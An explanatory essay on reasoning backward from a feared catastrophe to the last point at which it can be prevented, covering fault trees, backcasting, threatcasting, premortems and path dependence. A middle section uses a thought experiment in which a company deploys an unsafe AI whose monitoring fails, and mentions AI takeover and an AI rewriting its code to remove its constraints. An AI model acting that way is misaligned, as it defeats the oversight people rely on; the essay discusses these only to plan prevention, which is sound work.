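# Reasoning Backward from a Catastrophe to the Last Point at Which It Can Be Prevented

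## What it means to reason backward from a catastrophe

Reasoning backward from a catastrophe is a planning method for finding the latest moment at which action can still prevent it. The planner names an event she fears, asks what would have to happen just before it, and repeats the question for each answer until she reaches something that a person or an institution could change today.

For someone who wants to stop a disaster, the date that matters is usually when action can still succeed, which may be years or even centuries before the disaster itself. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020). After putting the chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact at one in six, he explained that in deciding what counts as a failure, we should "focus on the time of action", "when you can do something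 about it", rather than the time of the event. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, an October 2020 essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, quotes the remark and applies it to people who plan their careers around the date when AI systems might seize political control of the world. He argues that by then the chance to change course may be long gone.

Ord illustrated this with an asteroid. Astronomers might compute the day of impact well ahead, but the day to plan around is the last one on which humanity could launch a programme to deflect it, or could start storing food and still store enough. Six years later he applied the same reasoning to AI forecasts. He told Wiblin (2026) that the most important use of such a forecast is to set the deadline for having an impact. He therefore forecasts when systems capable of taking over the world will arrive,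 whether or not they ever do so. His median date for their arrival is 2038.

### Backchaining and forward chaining

*Backchaining* means reasoning from an outcome to its immediate preconditions, then to theirs, until one reaches something one can act on now. A *precondition* is an event or state that a given path needs in order to reach the outcome.

Suppose a family is going away for a week in January and dreads coming home to a flooded house. For the house to flood, water has to run for hours from a broken pipe with nobody there to stop it. That requires a split pipe, a water supply that is on, and a turn to mild weather, because ice plugs the split until it melts. The pipe splits when the water inside it freezes, which happens when an unheated house is exposed to a hard frost. The family can't control the frost or the thaw, but it can control the heating and the main valve. Working backward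 from the flood therefore leads to two things it can do before it leaves: keep the heating on low, or shut off the water and drain the pipes.

*Forward chaining* means reasoning from the present situation and the available actions to their consequences. The same family would start from its usual list for going away (stop the newspaper, lock the windows, turn off the heating to save money) and follow each item to its results. Following "turn off the heating" far enough also leads to the split pipe, but most items on the list don't lead to a flood, and people in a hurry stop after a step or two. However, forward chaining can turn up consequences nobody was looking for, whereas backchaining from the flood would teach the family nothing about burglars.

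Whether it takes less work to reason forward or backward depends on how the possibilities branch. *Why people predict backward or forward* compares a computational model that predicts a state's successors with one that predicts its predecessors. The backward model needed fewer predictions in tasks where possible future events outnumber past ones, and the forward model needed fewer where past events outnumber future ones. The tasks were artificial, something like mazes, and the links between events could be learned, so the result is only a guide, though a useful one, for planners who have to guess at the links. The family's week away could turn out in any number of ways and only a few routes end in a flood, which favours starting from the flood. If a catastrophe has hundreds of unrelated causes, the backward search widens at every step and may never reach the present.

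### Backward induction, backcasting and threatcasting

Reasoning backward from a catastrophe is different from *backward induction*, a similar-sounding procedure in game theory. Game theorists start from every possible end of a game, assign each a value, work out the best move at every position one step earlier, and repeat this until they reach the opening. In one game, two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A player who faces one or two sticks wins at once. A player who faces three loses, since either move leaves the opponent with one or two. A player who faces four or five can leave three and so wins, and a player who faces six loses again. Continuing this way gives a result for every position. With best play, the player whose turn it is loses if the number of sticks is a multiple of three and wins otherwise.

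Backward induction requires a complete list of the moves and a value for every ending. Backchaining requires neither, since it starts from a single outcome and follows only the paths that lead there. It can therefore be used on problems where nobody could write out the whole game, which include nearly every problem of public policy. But a planner who has blocked every route to one catastrophe has not compared the outcomes that could happen instead, and one of them may be worse. Backward induction would include that comparison, because it gives every ending a value.

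*Backcasting* is closer to this kind of reasoning, though it starts from a future that people want. John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 as a method of analysing energy policy, and credited Amory Lovins, who had reasoned backward about energy supply during the 1970s. *Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, reports that in those early studies experts set out a desirable future and analysts then examined how feasible it was. Robinson's definition, which The Cynefin Co (2012) reproduces from a later article on the method, contrasts likely futures with "how desirable futures can be obtained", and he called the approach explicitly normative. Mander and colleagues (2008) find that most scenarios are instead prospective, meaning that they extend present trends to project where we will be, while backcasting scenarios set out how to get where we want to be. Backcasting usually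 has a long horizon, and Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years.

Preventing a catastrophe differs from backcasting, in which a planner works backward from a desired future, even if that future is simply one without the catastrophe. A planner who wants to reach a good future needs only one path that works, while one who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to deal with every path that leads to it, or find a step that they share. Overlooking a path in the first case means a missed opportunity, but in the second it may allow the catastrophe to happen. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in a guide for officials, warns that people can be subject to optimism bias even when they work backward, and that backcasting does not support divergent thinking. It advises them to identify the range of possible futures in a separate exercise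 beforehand. That advice is, if anything, more pressing for a planner who starts from a disaster, because the vivid chain of events that she has just worked out will look like the only one.

*Threatcasting* is a method that begins from feared futures. The futurist Brian David Johnson began using it in 2011. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University later set up a laboratory for it and held their first joint session in August 2016. A threatcasting group collects material from social science, technical research, economics, interviews with experts and science fiction. Participants use this material to write short stories set ten years ahead, in both desirable and undesirable futures, each about a particular person doing something in a particular place. They then work out what people could do now, and at intervals over the ten years, to bring about or disrupt a given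 future. They also choose "flags", events that would show the world was moving toward the future in the story.

Threatcasting's flags are the part most worth borrowing, because a chain of preconditions is of little use to someone who cannot tell how far along it the world is. Threatcasting is less useful for setting dates. Its ten-year horizon is a convention of the exercise rather than a property of the threat, and people can write a detailed, absorbing story without estimating how probable it is or when it would become too late to act.

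### The terms

Most of this kind of thinking has been about existential catastrophes. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, Ord defined an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples would include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that never ended.

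Ord argues that humanity cannot learn to avoid an existential catastrophe by trial and error, because there is no second attempt, so it has to act beforehand. His definition dates the catastrophe in an unusual way. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he says it happens when humanity's potential is lost, regardless of when the deaths come. He had told MacAskill that climate change would not kill us this century, if it kills us at all, yet his book gives it about one chance in a thousand of being an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The two statements are consistent if he is counting the loss of the last chance to avert the outcome. An existential catastrophe could then happen on a day when nobody died and nobody noticed. For planning, it is clearer to use "catastrophe" for the feared event and another term for the deadline for preventing it.

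The *last feasible point* is the latest moment at which a given actor, with given means, can still prevent the catastrophe with a stated probability. Once it has passed, most writers speak of a *point of no return*, though they disagree about how much influence must be lost before the phrase applies. A *point of intervention* is any place on a path to the catastrophe where some action could stop or divert it. The heating and the main valve were two such places.

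An actor's *means* are the actions the actor can take, and how strong and fast those actions are. Whether there is a last day for prevention can depend on them, as the asteroid example shows. Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that he had been surprised to learn that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity's survival. An asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across, so changing its momentum is a thousand times harder. With those methods there is no last day for deflecting it, however early the warning, though there might still be a last day for storing food.

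*Lead time* is the time between the decision to act and the effect of the action. Suppose the family has left the water on and the heating off, a pipe has split in the frost, and the thaw is forecast for noon on Tuesday. The family is four hours' drive away, so to shut the valve themselves, they must leave by 8 a.m. A neighbour with a key who is ten minutes from the valve can wait until 11:50. The last feasible point is almost four hours later for the neighbour, even though the flood and the thaw are the same.

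The definition includes a probability because the forecast may be wrong. *Risk tolerance* is the probability of catastrophe that the planner accepts even if the action is taken. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the thaw comes before nine, a family that accepts at most that risk has to leave by five to reach the valve by nine.

The neighbour can help only if the family gave him a key before they left, because a key in a coat pocket four hours away is useless. This is an example of *path dependence*, which means that what can happen later in a process depends on which events came earlier and in what order. Path dependence can end in *lock-in*, a state that persists because leaving it has become very hard or impossible. A situation is *unrecoverable* when no one can return it to an acceptable state, now or later. Extinction is unrecoverable, but a flooded house is not, because builders can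 repair it and insurers can pay for the work.

Anyone who uses the method must work out what has to happen before the catastrophe, how long someone can still prevent it, and how to tell when it is too late.

What has to happen first depends on the structure of the catastrophe. Safety engineers have long analysed this with fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into the combinations of failures that would produce it. The last date on which someone can stop it depends on how fast the process runs, how long the remedy takes, and how much risk the planner will accept. Knowing whether that date has passed may be the hardest part. The family has a weather forecast and a neighbour who can look through the window, but in a slower or less familiar process the last feasible point may go by without any visible sign. People may then give up while they could still prevent the catastrophe, or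 keep trying to prevent it when they should be preparing to survive it.

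## Tracing a catastrophe back to its preconditions

Safety engineers have the most exact procedure for backchaining from a disaster. It has five steps, and the result is a fault tree.

1. Fix the end event, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "The house is damaged" would bring in burglars and storms. "Water runs for hours in the empty house" leaves them out.
2. Ask what must immediately precede that event. Someone who jumps straight from the flood to the frost will miss the open valve, and will also miss the neighbour who could have closed it.
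3. Mark how the answers combine. If the event needs all of them, join them with AND. If any one of them would be enough, join them with OR.
4. Treat each answer as a new event and repeat the question.
5. End a branch at an event that someone can influence. End it also at an event that nobody can influence, such as the weather, if going further back would turn up nothing to do.

Deciding where to stop takes judgement. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) use the example of a telephone on a desk. If the bell is too quiet, the analyst can examine only the telephone and the room. If there is static on the line, she has to include the wires outside and perhaps the local network. She must also choose how small the parts should be, since studying a telephone's molecules would not help her repair it. If money, time or staff run short,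 Vesely and colleagues advise drawing a narrower boundary and expecting to learn less.

The analyst also needs to set a boundary in time. Vesely and colleagues note that a man who trades in his car every two years needs a different maintenance policy from someone who plans to keep the car for as long as it lasts. The time boundary matters even more with slow catastrophes, because a planner who looks ten years ahead will miss a danger that takes fifteen years to develop.

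NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and that this discouraged the agency from further numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime NASA relied on qualitative methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, a form of forward chaining in which the analyst asks how each component could fail and follows the consequences. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic methods after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

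### A small tree with numbers

Suppose the family that is going away in January now plans to shut the main valve, leave the heating on low and ask the neighbour to look in every day. Any of these precautions could fail. The washing-machine hose could also burst, which has nothing to do with frost. With invented probabilities for the week, the tree looks like this:

- Water runs for hours in the empty house (AND)
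  - The family forgets to shut the main valve: 1 in 10
  - The neighbour doesn't look in: 1 in 4
  - Water escapes somewhere (OR)
    - The washing-machine hose bursts: 1 in 500
    - A pipe freezes, splits and thaws (AND)
      - The boiler stops: 1 in 20
      - A hard frost comes, and then a thaw: 1 in 5

Engineers call the flood the *top event*, the ANDs and ORs *gates*, and the events at the ends of the branches *basic events*. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) defines a *cut set* as a set of basic events that together ensure the top event. A cut set is *minimal* if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer ensures the top event. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Minimal Cut Set Approach* includes human failures along with failed components, which suits this tree because the family may forget and the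 neighbour may not come.

The tree has two minimal cut sets. One consists of the open valve, the absent neighbour, the stopped boiler and the frost with its thaw. The other consists of the open valve, the absent neighbour and the burst hose. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of their probabilities:

- Split pipe: 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1 in 4,000
- Burst hose: 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/500 = 1 in 20,000

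Adding the two gives 3 in 10,000. The true figure is very slightly lower, because the sum double-counts any week in which both the pipe and the hose fail. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) therefore describes cut sets as an approximate solution to a fault tree, and teaches analysts to use them to find a system's vulnerabilities and calculate each basic event's importance.

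The family can do the same by changing one number at a time. If it makes sure to shut the valve, the probability falls to zero. If it buys a boiler that never stops, a 1 in 20,000 chance remains because the hose can still burst. If it forgets about the pipes and turns the heating off to save money, the probability rises to about 1 in 200.

Vatn also defines a *path set*, a set of basic events whose joint non-occurrence guarantees that the top event does not happen. Path sets are more useful than cut sets for preventing a catastrophe, because each one is a complete prevention plan. A shut valve is a path set on its own, and so is a neighbour who reliably comes, but a sound boiler must be combined with a hose that holds. The family could have found the valve without drawing the tree, but the tree shows that the valve is a better point of intervention than the boiler because it belongs to every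 minimal cut set, while the boiler belongs to only one.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption of independence. The frost that splits a pipe also ices the roads, so the neighbour may stay at home, and boilers break down more often in severe cold. Suppose that in a week of hard frost there is a three in four chance that the neighbour fails to come and a one in five chance that the boiler stops. The split-pipe cut set then has a probability of 3 in 1,000, which is twelve times the earlier figure, though the family has taken the same precautions. Calculations for larger catastrophes can have the same weakness. A war could release a pathogen and also close the hospitals that would have contained it, and an analyst who multiplied the two probabilities as if the events were independent would badly underestimate the risk.

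Engineers can often take failure rates from records of similar pumps and valves, but nobody has such records for the collapse of a civilisation. Cut sets don't depend on probabilities, however, so a planner can still work out which combinations of events would be enough to cause a collapse and which events those combinations share.

A safeguard can also change the system that the tree describes. Vesely and colleagues point out that a four-engined aircraft that loses an engine becomes a different system, with different landing characteristics. Losing two engines could produce any of six systems, depending on which two have failed. They say that a system redesigned after an analysis needs a new analysis. The family's precautions also change the system, because the neighbour needs a key, and a spare key gives a burglar one more way to get in.

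### Starting from the goal or from the harm

A fault tree has a harm at the top. Many people plan from a goal instead, and a thought experiment from AI safety research shows how that can go wrong. A bomb is about to explode, and someone has to make sure nobody gets hurt. Working backward from that goal, she reasons that she should defuse the bomb, that she would have to learn about bombs to do so, and that she could take a class to learn. Each step makes sense, but the bomb will explode long before the class is over.

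Suppose she asks instead why the explosion would hurt anyone. The timer will reach zero and let current flow from the battery into the explosive. The explosion will throw bits of metal at high speed, and people are standing close by with nothing to shield them. If this account is complete, the harm requires every step in it, so she can keep people safe by breaking any one of them. She would still need some knowledge of bombs to stop the timer or disconnect the battery, but not to tell everyone to run or to get them behind a thick wall.

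Both lines of thought are backchaining, since both run from an outcome to its preconditions, but they start from different gates. The goal sits above an OR gate with many branches, because the failure of any step would keep people safe, and a person in a hurry tends to follow the first branch she thinks of. The harm sits above an AND gate, so to describe it properly she has to write down every step, and each one is a place where she might intervene. She will probably also find it easier to be specific about an explosion she expects than about a rescue she has yet to invent.

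She can save effort by breaking down only the steps that more work could plausibly turn from true to false. Take the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will turn out badly. Its steps are roughly that developers will build AGI, that the systems will pursue large, long-term goals, that those goals won't be the ones people want, and that companies will deploy the systems widely anyway. If she thinks commercial pressure is too strong to resist, she will leave the steps about building and deployment alone and look harder at the steps about goals. She might ask, for example, how training could produce systems that don't pursue large, long-term goals. Someone with influence over regulators might sensibly choose the steps about building and deployment instead.

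Blocking one path to catastrophe does little good if disaster would come by default through others, as AI safety researchers who recommend this approach acknowledge. Similarly, a company that forbids its staff to use "password" as a password is slightly safer, but attackers can still guess other weak passwords or get in another way.

If a catastrophe can happen by three independent routes, each with a probability of 3 per cent, the total probability is just under 9 per cent. Closing one route lowers it to just under 6 per cent, which removes about a third of the danger. With twenty independent routes at 11 per cent each, the total is about 90 per cent, and closing one lowers it only to about 89 per cent. A planner would have to close nineteen of them to reach 11 per cent. She would do better to reason backward from a good outcome and look for something that makes the whole situation safe,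 as an engineer might replace a machine instead of repairing its faults one by one.

Arguments over strategy often come from disagreement about which of these situations people are in. Someone who expects a new technology to be safe unless something specific goes wrong will naturally list the things that could go wrong and deal with them, as investigators do after an air crash. The same list will seem like a distraction to someone who expects the technology to be dangerous unless everything goes right.

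A safeguard can also target a scenario that was never going to happen. Suppose a flawed argument has convinced a researcher that AI is dangerous because a ghost in the machine will rewrite its own code to remove the constraints on it. She might spend years on safeguards against AI systems that modify their own source code. With those safeguards in place, the argument would lose its force, but the danger would be smaller only if it really depended on self-modification. She should therefore be no more confident in the remedy than she is in the scenario behind it.

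### Starting from the last links

Most projects begin with similar steps, such as thinking hard about the problem, talking to experts and finding good colleagues. These steps are sensible, but they apply equally to preventing a pandemic and opening a restaurant, so they won't help a planner choose between strategies. Some people who work on AI safety therefore start from the catastrophe and ask how someone's action in the last few steps before it could change the outcome.

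In one version of the exercise, an imaginary company called Magma develops a very powerful AI system. Its employees run safety checks, judge the system safe enough and deploy it gradually, with monitoring. The system turns out to be unsafe and the monitoring inadequate, and a catastrophe follows. The planner supposes that she could have done something to avert it. She would have had to change at least one of the company, the system and the world that the system damages.

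She could have changed the system, for instance by developing a monitoring tool early enough for Magma to detect the danger and stop the deployment. A treaty, employees who refused to work on unsafe systems, or her own deciding vote could have changed the company's decision. Or she could have left Magma alone and made the world harder to damage. If the fear was that the system would design a pathogen, that could have meant regulating the firms that make DNA to order.

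Writing out the last links before the catastrophe exposes gaps that are easy to miss when reasoning forward from a plan. For example, one plan is to found a more careful company and overtake Magma. Even if the careful company gets ahead, Magma will still deploy its system at about the same time as before, so the plan is incomplete. The careful company would have to use its lead for something, such as developing safety tools or persuading Magma to wait. Likewise, a monitoring tool averts nothing unless Magma knows about it, can use it and has a reason to. Those three conditions and the tool itself are all inputs to an AND gate, and researchers who concentrate on the tool may neglect the other three.

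The intervention only has to prevent this catastrophe, not make AI safe forever. It may gain just a few months, in which somebody else could find a more durable solution.

This exercise, though, encourages a planner to look for a story in which her own action is decisive. She will tend to find one in which she gains a great deal of power and uses it well, and there is little historical reason to trust such plans. Most people influence large events indirectly, by helping someone who helps someone else. A planner looking for a decisive role may overlook this kind of help even where it does the most good.

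A sound chain also shows only that an action would help, not that it is the best one available. Suppose preventing a catastrophe requires a treaty, a treaty requires politicians, politicians listen to the public, and one's friends belong to the public. Persuading one's friends would then help, but writing to a legislator might help much more, and the chain would not show this.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide the chain of events leading to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Humanity dies out only if all three layers fail. *Prevention*, in their narrow sense, keeps a catastrophe from starting. *Response* keeps one that has started from growing to a global scale, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

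To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a dangerous engineered virus escapes from a laboratory, a 1 in 5 chance that an escaped virus causes a global catastrophe, and a 1 in 50 chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is then 1 in 2,500. The argument for working on every layer starts from the fact that halving any of the three numbers also halves the chance of extinction. Better laboratories, faster vaccines and well-stocked refuges could therefore each do the same amount of good.

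As in the flooded house, the numbers are not independent. Each one is the chance of failure *given* that the layer before it has failed, and a virus that gets past the best containment efforts is probably an unusually bad one. The division is also much coarser than a fault tree, and may be most useful as a check on one. If every intervention a planner has found would keep the virus in the laboratory, she has not yet considered what people could do after it escapes.

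### Objections from chess and naval war

Critics of backchaining point out that chess players rarely plan this way. A player would be foolish to decide on the first move that she will eventually mate a lone king with a king and rook, and to work backward from there, because there are too many moves in between. She tries to win material and keep her king safe, and starts to plan a particular mate when the end is near. The critics recommend that anyone with a distant goal likewise build up money, skills, allies and knowledge, which are useful in many possible futures. A chain that leads to one particular future may tie up all of these in preparations for something that never happens.

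Their real-life example is the Japanese navy in the Second World War. Japan had defeated Russia in 1905 after destroying a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Its strategists expected a war with the United States to culminate in a similar battle, and they reasoned backward from that battle to the kinds of ships Japan should build. They called the doctrine *Kantai Kessen*, or decisive battle. Japanese submarines concentrated on weakening the American fleet before the battle and neglected American merchant shipping, and the navy gave Japan's own merchant ships too little protection. American officers had begun with similar ideas, but the losses at Pearl Harbor forced them to find another strategy. They advanced from island to island, making small gains and fighting large battles when circumstances favoured it.

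The example is weaker than it looks, because American industry could build far more ships than Japanese industry could, and Japan might have lost with any doctrine. A decisive battle may even have been its only real chance, in which case the strategists were right to prepare for one. Their clearest mistake was to reason backward only from a single route to victory, when they also needed to reason backward from defeat. If they had put "Japan loses the war" at the top of a fault tree, the loss of the merchant ships that supplied the home islands would have been an obvious branch.

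Chess is also a hard case because of its high backward branching factor, the number of different states that could come just before a given one. A game can end in a vast number of mating positions, and each could have arisen from many others, so the search widens with every step back. The outcomes of wars and policies can be traced back along fewer broad routes. Before the war, a Japanese planner could have listed and examined the main ways of stopping Western powers from breaking up the empire: persuade them not to intervene, deter them with a threat, defeat their armies on land, or control the sea.

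People seem to adjust to branching without instruction, at least in simple cases. *Why people predict backward or forward* presents a computational model that favours whichever direction requires fewer predictions, and reports six studies with human participants. Participants learned over many trials which emoji tended to lead to which others, then chose the actions most likely to bring up an emoji that carried a large reward. They predicted backward when each starting point led to many outcomes, and switched to predicting forward when many starting points led to a few outcomes. The causes of a war are much harder to know than the rules of this task, but the results suggest that the choice of direction is a practical matter.

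In chess, knowledge of endgame positions is useful long before a player reaches them. A king and two knights cannot force mate against a lone king, so a player who knows this will avoid exchanges that would leave her with only those pieces. She can decide this many moves earlier, without working out the sequence of moves that would lead from her current position to that endgame.

A planner can also search from both ends at once. In the blog post *What can I gain if, rather than planning into the future* (2018), act65 gives an example in which every state has two neighbours and the goal is six steps away. A search from one end has to look at 2⁶, or 64, states, while two three-step searches, one from the start and one from the goal, look at 2 × 2³, or 16. The advantage grows with distance. At twenty steps, a search from one end covers more than a million states, while two ten-step searches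 cover about two thousand. However, act65 notes that the planner must also compare the two sets of results to see whether the searches have met.

In ordinary planning, this comparison uses two lists. A planner works a few steps back from the catastrophe and a few steps forward from present trends and habits, then looks for events that appear on both lists. In the example of the flooded house, "the heating is off" is both a precondition of a split pipe and one of the family's usual ways of saving money. The family ought to worry about it more than if it appeared on only one list.

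Another way to deal with a long chain is to work on several time scales. Suppose the founder of a software company wants to sell it eventually. On the scale of years, she reasons back from the sale to the release of a new version. On the scale of weeks, she reasons from the release to a bug that somebody has to fix, and on the scale of an afternoon, from the bug to a few lines of code that would record what the program is doing. She doesn't plan next year's release in that much detail, because most of it would be wrong by then. Chess players do something similar when they aim for a stronger position on one side of the board and work out exact moves only for the next exchange. Someone who fears a catastrophe decades away could keep the distant links broad (which governments would have to agree, what technology would have to exist) and work out the details of only the nearest ones.

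Despite these replies, building general advantage is still good advice for someone who doesn't yet know which catastrophe to expect, or who sees many paths to catastrophe but no step they share. However, the advice relies on knowing what an advantage looks like, and people's intuitions about this are likely to be worst in unfamiliar fields, such as technologies nobody has built yet. In 1968 North Vietnam and its allies lost the Tet Offensive militarily and came out of it weaker by any general measure of advantage. But the offensive turned the American public against the war, and by many accounts this mattered more than the losses. An American planner who had worked backward from the South's defeat might have arrived at the morale of American voters, and then asked what would damage it most.

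General resources also have to be turned into what the specific threat requires before it is too late. Money will not stop an epidemic next month if the vaccine takes a year to develop.

Another danger is a chain written only for show. Someone who has already decided what to work on can usually write a chain from it to a grand objective, and writing it may make her less willing to change her mind. Plain curiosity would probably serve her better, since a curious person keeps coming across facts that could alter her plans. But curiosity can fail too, as Vesely and colleagues illustrate with the well-funded Professor Jones. He investigates one part of a problem, finds a fascinating question there, follows it to another, and by the time somebody has to make the decision, he is far from the information it requires. An honest chain would have kept him closer to what the decision required.

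### Imagining that the failure has already happened

When a planner fixes the end event, she temporarily treats it as something that has happened. Psychologists have tested whether this helps people find causes, mostly through an exercise for project teams called a *premortem*. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommended it to managers. The team leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason she can think of for the failure, and the members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all. Klein expected the exercise to make it safe for people to voice doubts. In one of his examples, a team was designing algorithms for military planners, and a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to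 have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

Klein's article also includes the often-repeated claim that imagining an event as having already occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But according to the economist Jason Collins in *The premortem*, people in that experiment who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent *more* reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly".

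More reasons may still be useful, because a team that would have listed ten causes of failure might list thirteen, and one of the extra three might be a branch that everyone had missed. But if the extra causes were mostly far-fetched, the team would have wasted time adding them to the tree.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem against other ways of criticising a plan. According to Collins's summary, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions. Students in the premortem group, who imagined that the plan had already failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Veinott and colleagues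 attributed the initial loss to imagining the failure as certain and concentrating on reasons for it.

These results concern confidence, which is only indirectly related to the quality of a plan. People are usually overconfident about their plans, so losing some confidence is probably an improvement on average, though it would be a mistake if the plan was good.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) tested whether imagining any definite outcome would have the same effect. They gave 53 students a scenario in which their university had suffered a possible security breach and everyone had five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, and only they differed from the students who did the unrelated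 task. The effect was large (0.81 standard deviations), but its size is uncertain because the groups averaged fewer than twenty students. In another experiment, they found no significant difference between students who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups, but 43 students were too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The most useful evidence for backchaining comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, because it measured the quality of the risks people found. Collins reports that they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and only those scoring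 above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. The premortem teams found significantly more of these. The scenario came from a historical project in which a serious risk had surprised everyone, and the premortem teams were also better at finding that risk.

Finding a cause doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that each held a premortem early in a year-long game development project. Each team listed an average of 17.8 different reasons the project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, such as too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their games.

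Gandhi (2021) found in *Problems with Premortems* that premortems reduced overconfidence, but that people who did one tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. A fault tree branch that stops at such a cause gives the planner nothing to act on. A simple precaution is to go back over every branch that ends in bad luck and ask what somebody could have done to make the luck matter less. For example, the family can't prevent a frost, but it can make sure the heating is on during one.

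Imagining a catastrophe in detail also makes it seem more likely. In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll reported that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Research on hindsight has found a similar effect. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government health agency, summarises three experiments in which people who learned that an outcome had occurred came to see it as having been relatively inevitable, a tendency the summary calls "creeping determinism". One explanation, from a review reported by Medical Xpress (2012), is that when people can easily construct a story that leads to an outcome, they take the ease as a sign that the outcome was foreseeable. More elaborate explanations make the effect stronger.

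This is a problem for backchaining, because a longer chain is more elaborate and usually less probable. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, a five-step chain has a probability of 33 per cent and a ten-step chain 11 per cent. It is a mistake to find the ten-step chain more convincing because it accounts for everything.

Backward reasoning can also distort probabilities. *Why people predict backward or forward* notes that its model of backward prediction was efficient but not strictly accurate, because it was biased by base rates, meaning how often each starting point occurs. A common event precedes many things, so it will often precede the feared outcome whether or not it tends to cause it. In the family's tree, every flood from a split pipe follows a hard frost, but if the events are independent, the tree's probabilities imply that only 1 hard frost in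 800 leads to such a flood.

The remedy is to use backward reasoning to find the paths and forward reasoning to estimate how probable they are. A planner can start from the earliest precondition and estimate how often each step leads to the next. She can also explain how things could turn out otherwise, in as much detail as she gave the catastrophe. The family, for example, would write a few lines about all the winters when the ground froze hard and they came home to a dry house.

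## Why earlier choices close off later ones

A fault tree shows which events would together produce a catastrophe. It doesn't show that there will come a day after which nobody can prevent them. A planner who expects such a day is assuming four things:

1. Earlier events limit what can happen later.
2. The limits tighten with time, so waiting leaves her with fewer or weaker ways to act.
3. She can recognise the branching points before she reaches them.
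4. If she blocks one step, the process won't reach the same end by another route.

All four are true of the flooded house. A split pipe stays split, the family can do less from four hours away than it could at home, the forecast warns of the frost, and closing the main valve cuts off the water to every pipe. Wars, technologies and political institutions often satisfy only some of the four.

Social scientists have studied path dependence mostly in ordinary technologies such as railway tracks and typewriters. People don't fear a catastrophe from either, but both have histories long enough for researchers to see how one choice limited later ones and whether people ever escaped those limits.

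### How a choice outlasts the reasons for it

On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey for economic historians, traces this gauge to a few coal tramways near Newcastle, where horses pulled the carts. The engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience there. He used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, and many early builders in Britain, continental Europe and North America copied it. Engineers since then have usually favoured a wider gauge.

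Stephenson's gauge is still in use although his track and wagons wore out long ago. The economist Paul David listed three conditions that together can explain why. First, wheels have to fit the track, and a railway almost never replaces all its wagons and track at once, so each new piece must match the old ones. Second, a gauge becomes more useful to one railway as its neighbours adopt it, because trains can then run straight through (*increasing returns*). Third, a railway can't recover the money it has already put into its track (a *sunk investment*), so changing the gauge means paying twice. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and an estimated bill of 5 billion dollars has kept Spain from converting.

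People who benefit from an arrangement can also keep it going. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small wagons with outdated brakes, and collieries owned many of these wagons. The historian Scott, as reported by Puffert, estimates that modern wagons would have saved about 56 per cent in operating costs. But regulations required the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation, and no railway would have saved much until most of the old wagons were gone. Another historian, Van Vleck, defends the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, though Scott found few customers who benefited from them. The lock-in depended on property rights, and the wagons disappeared after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

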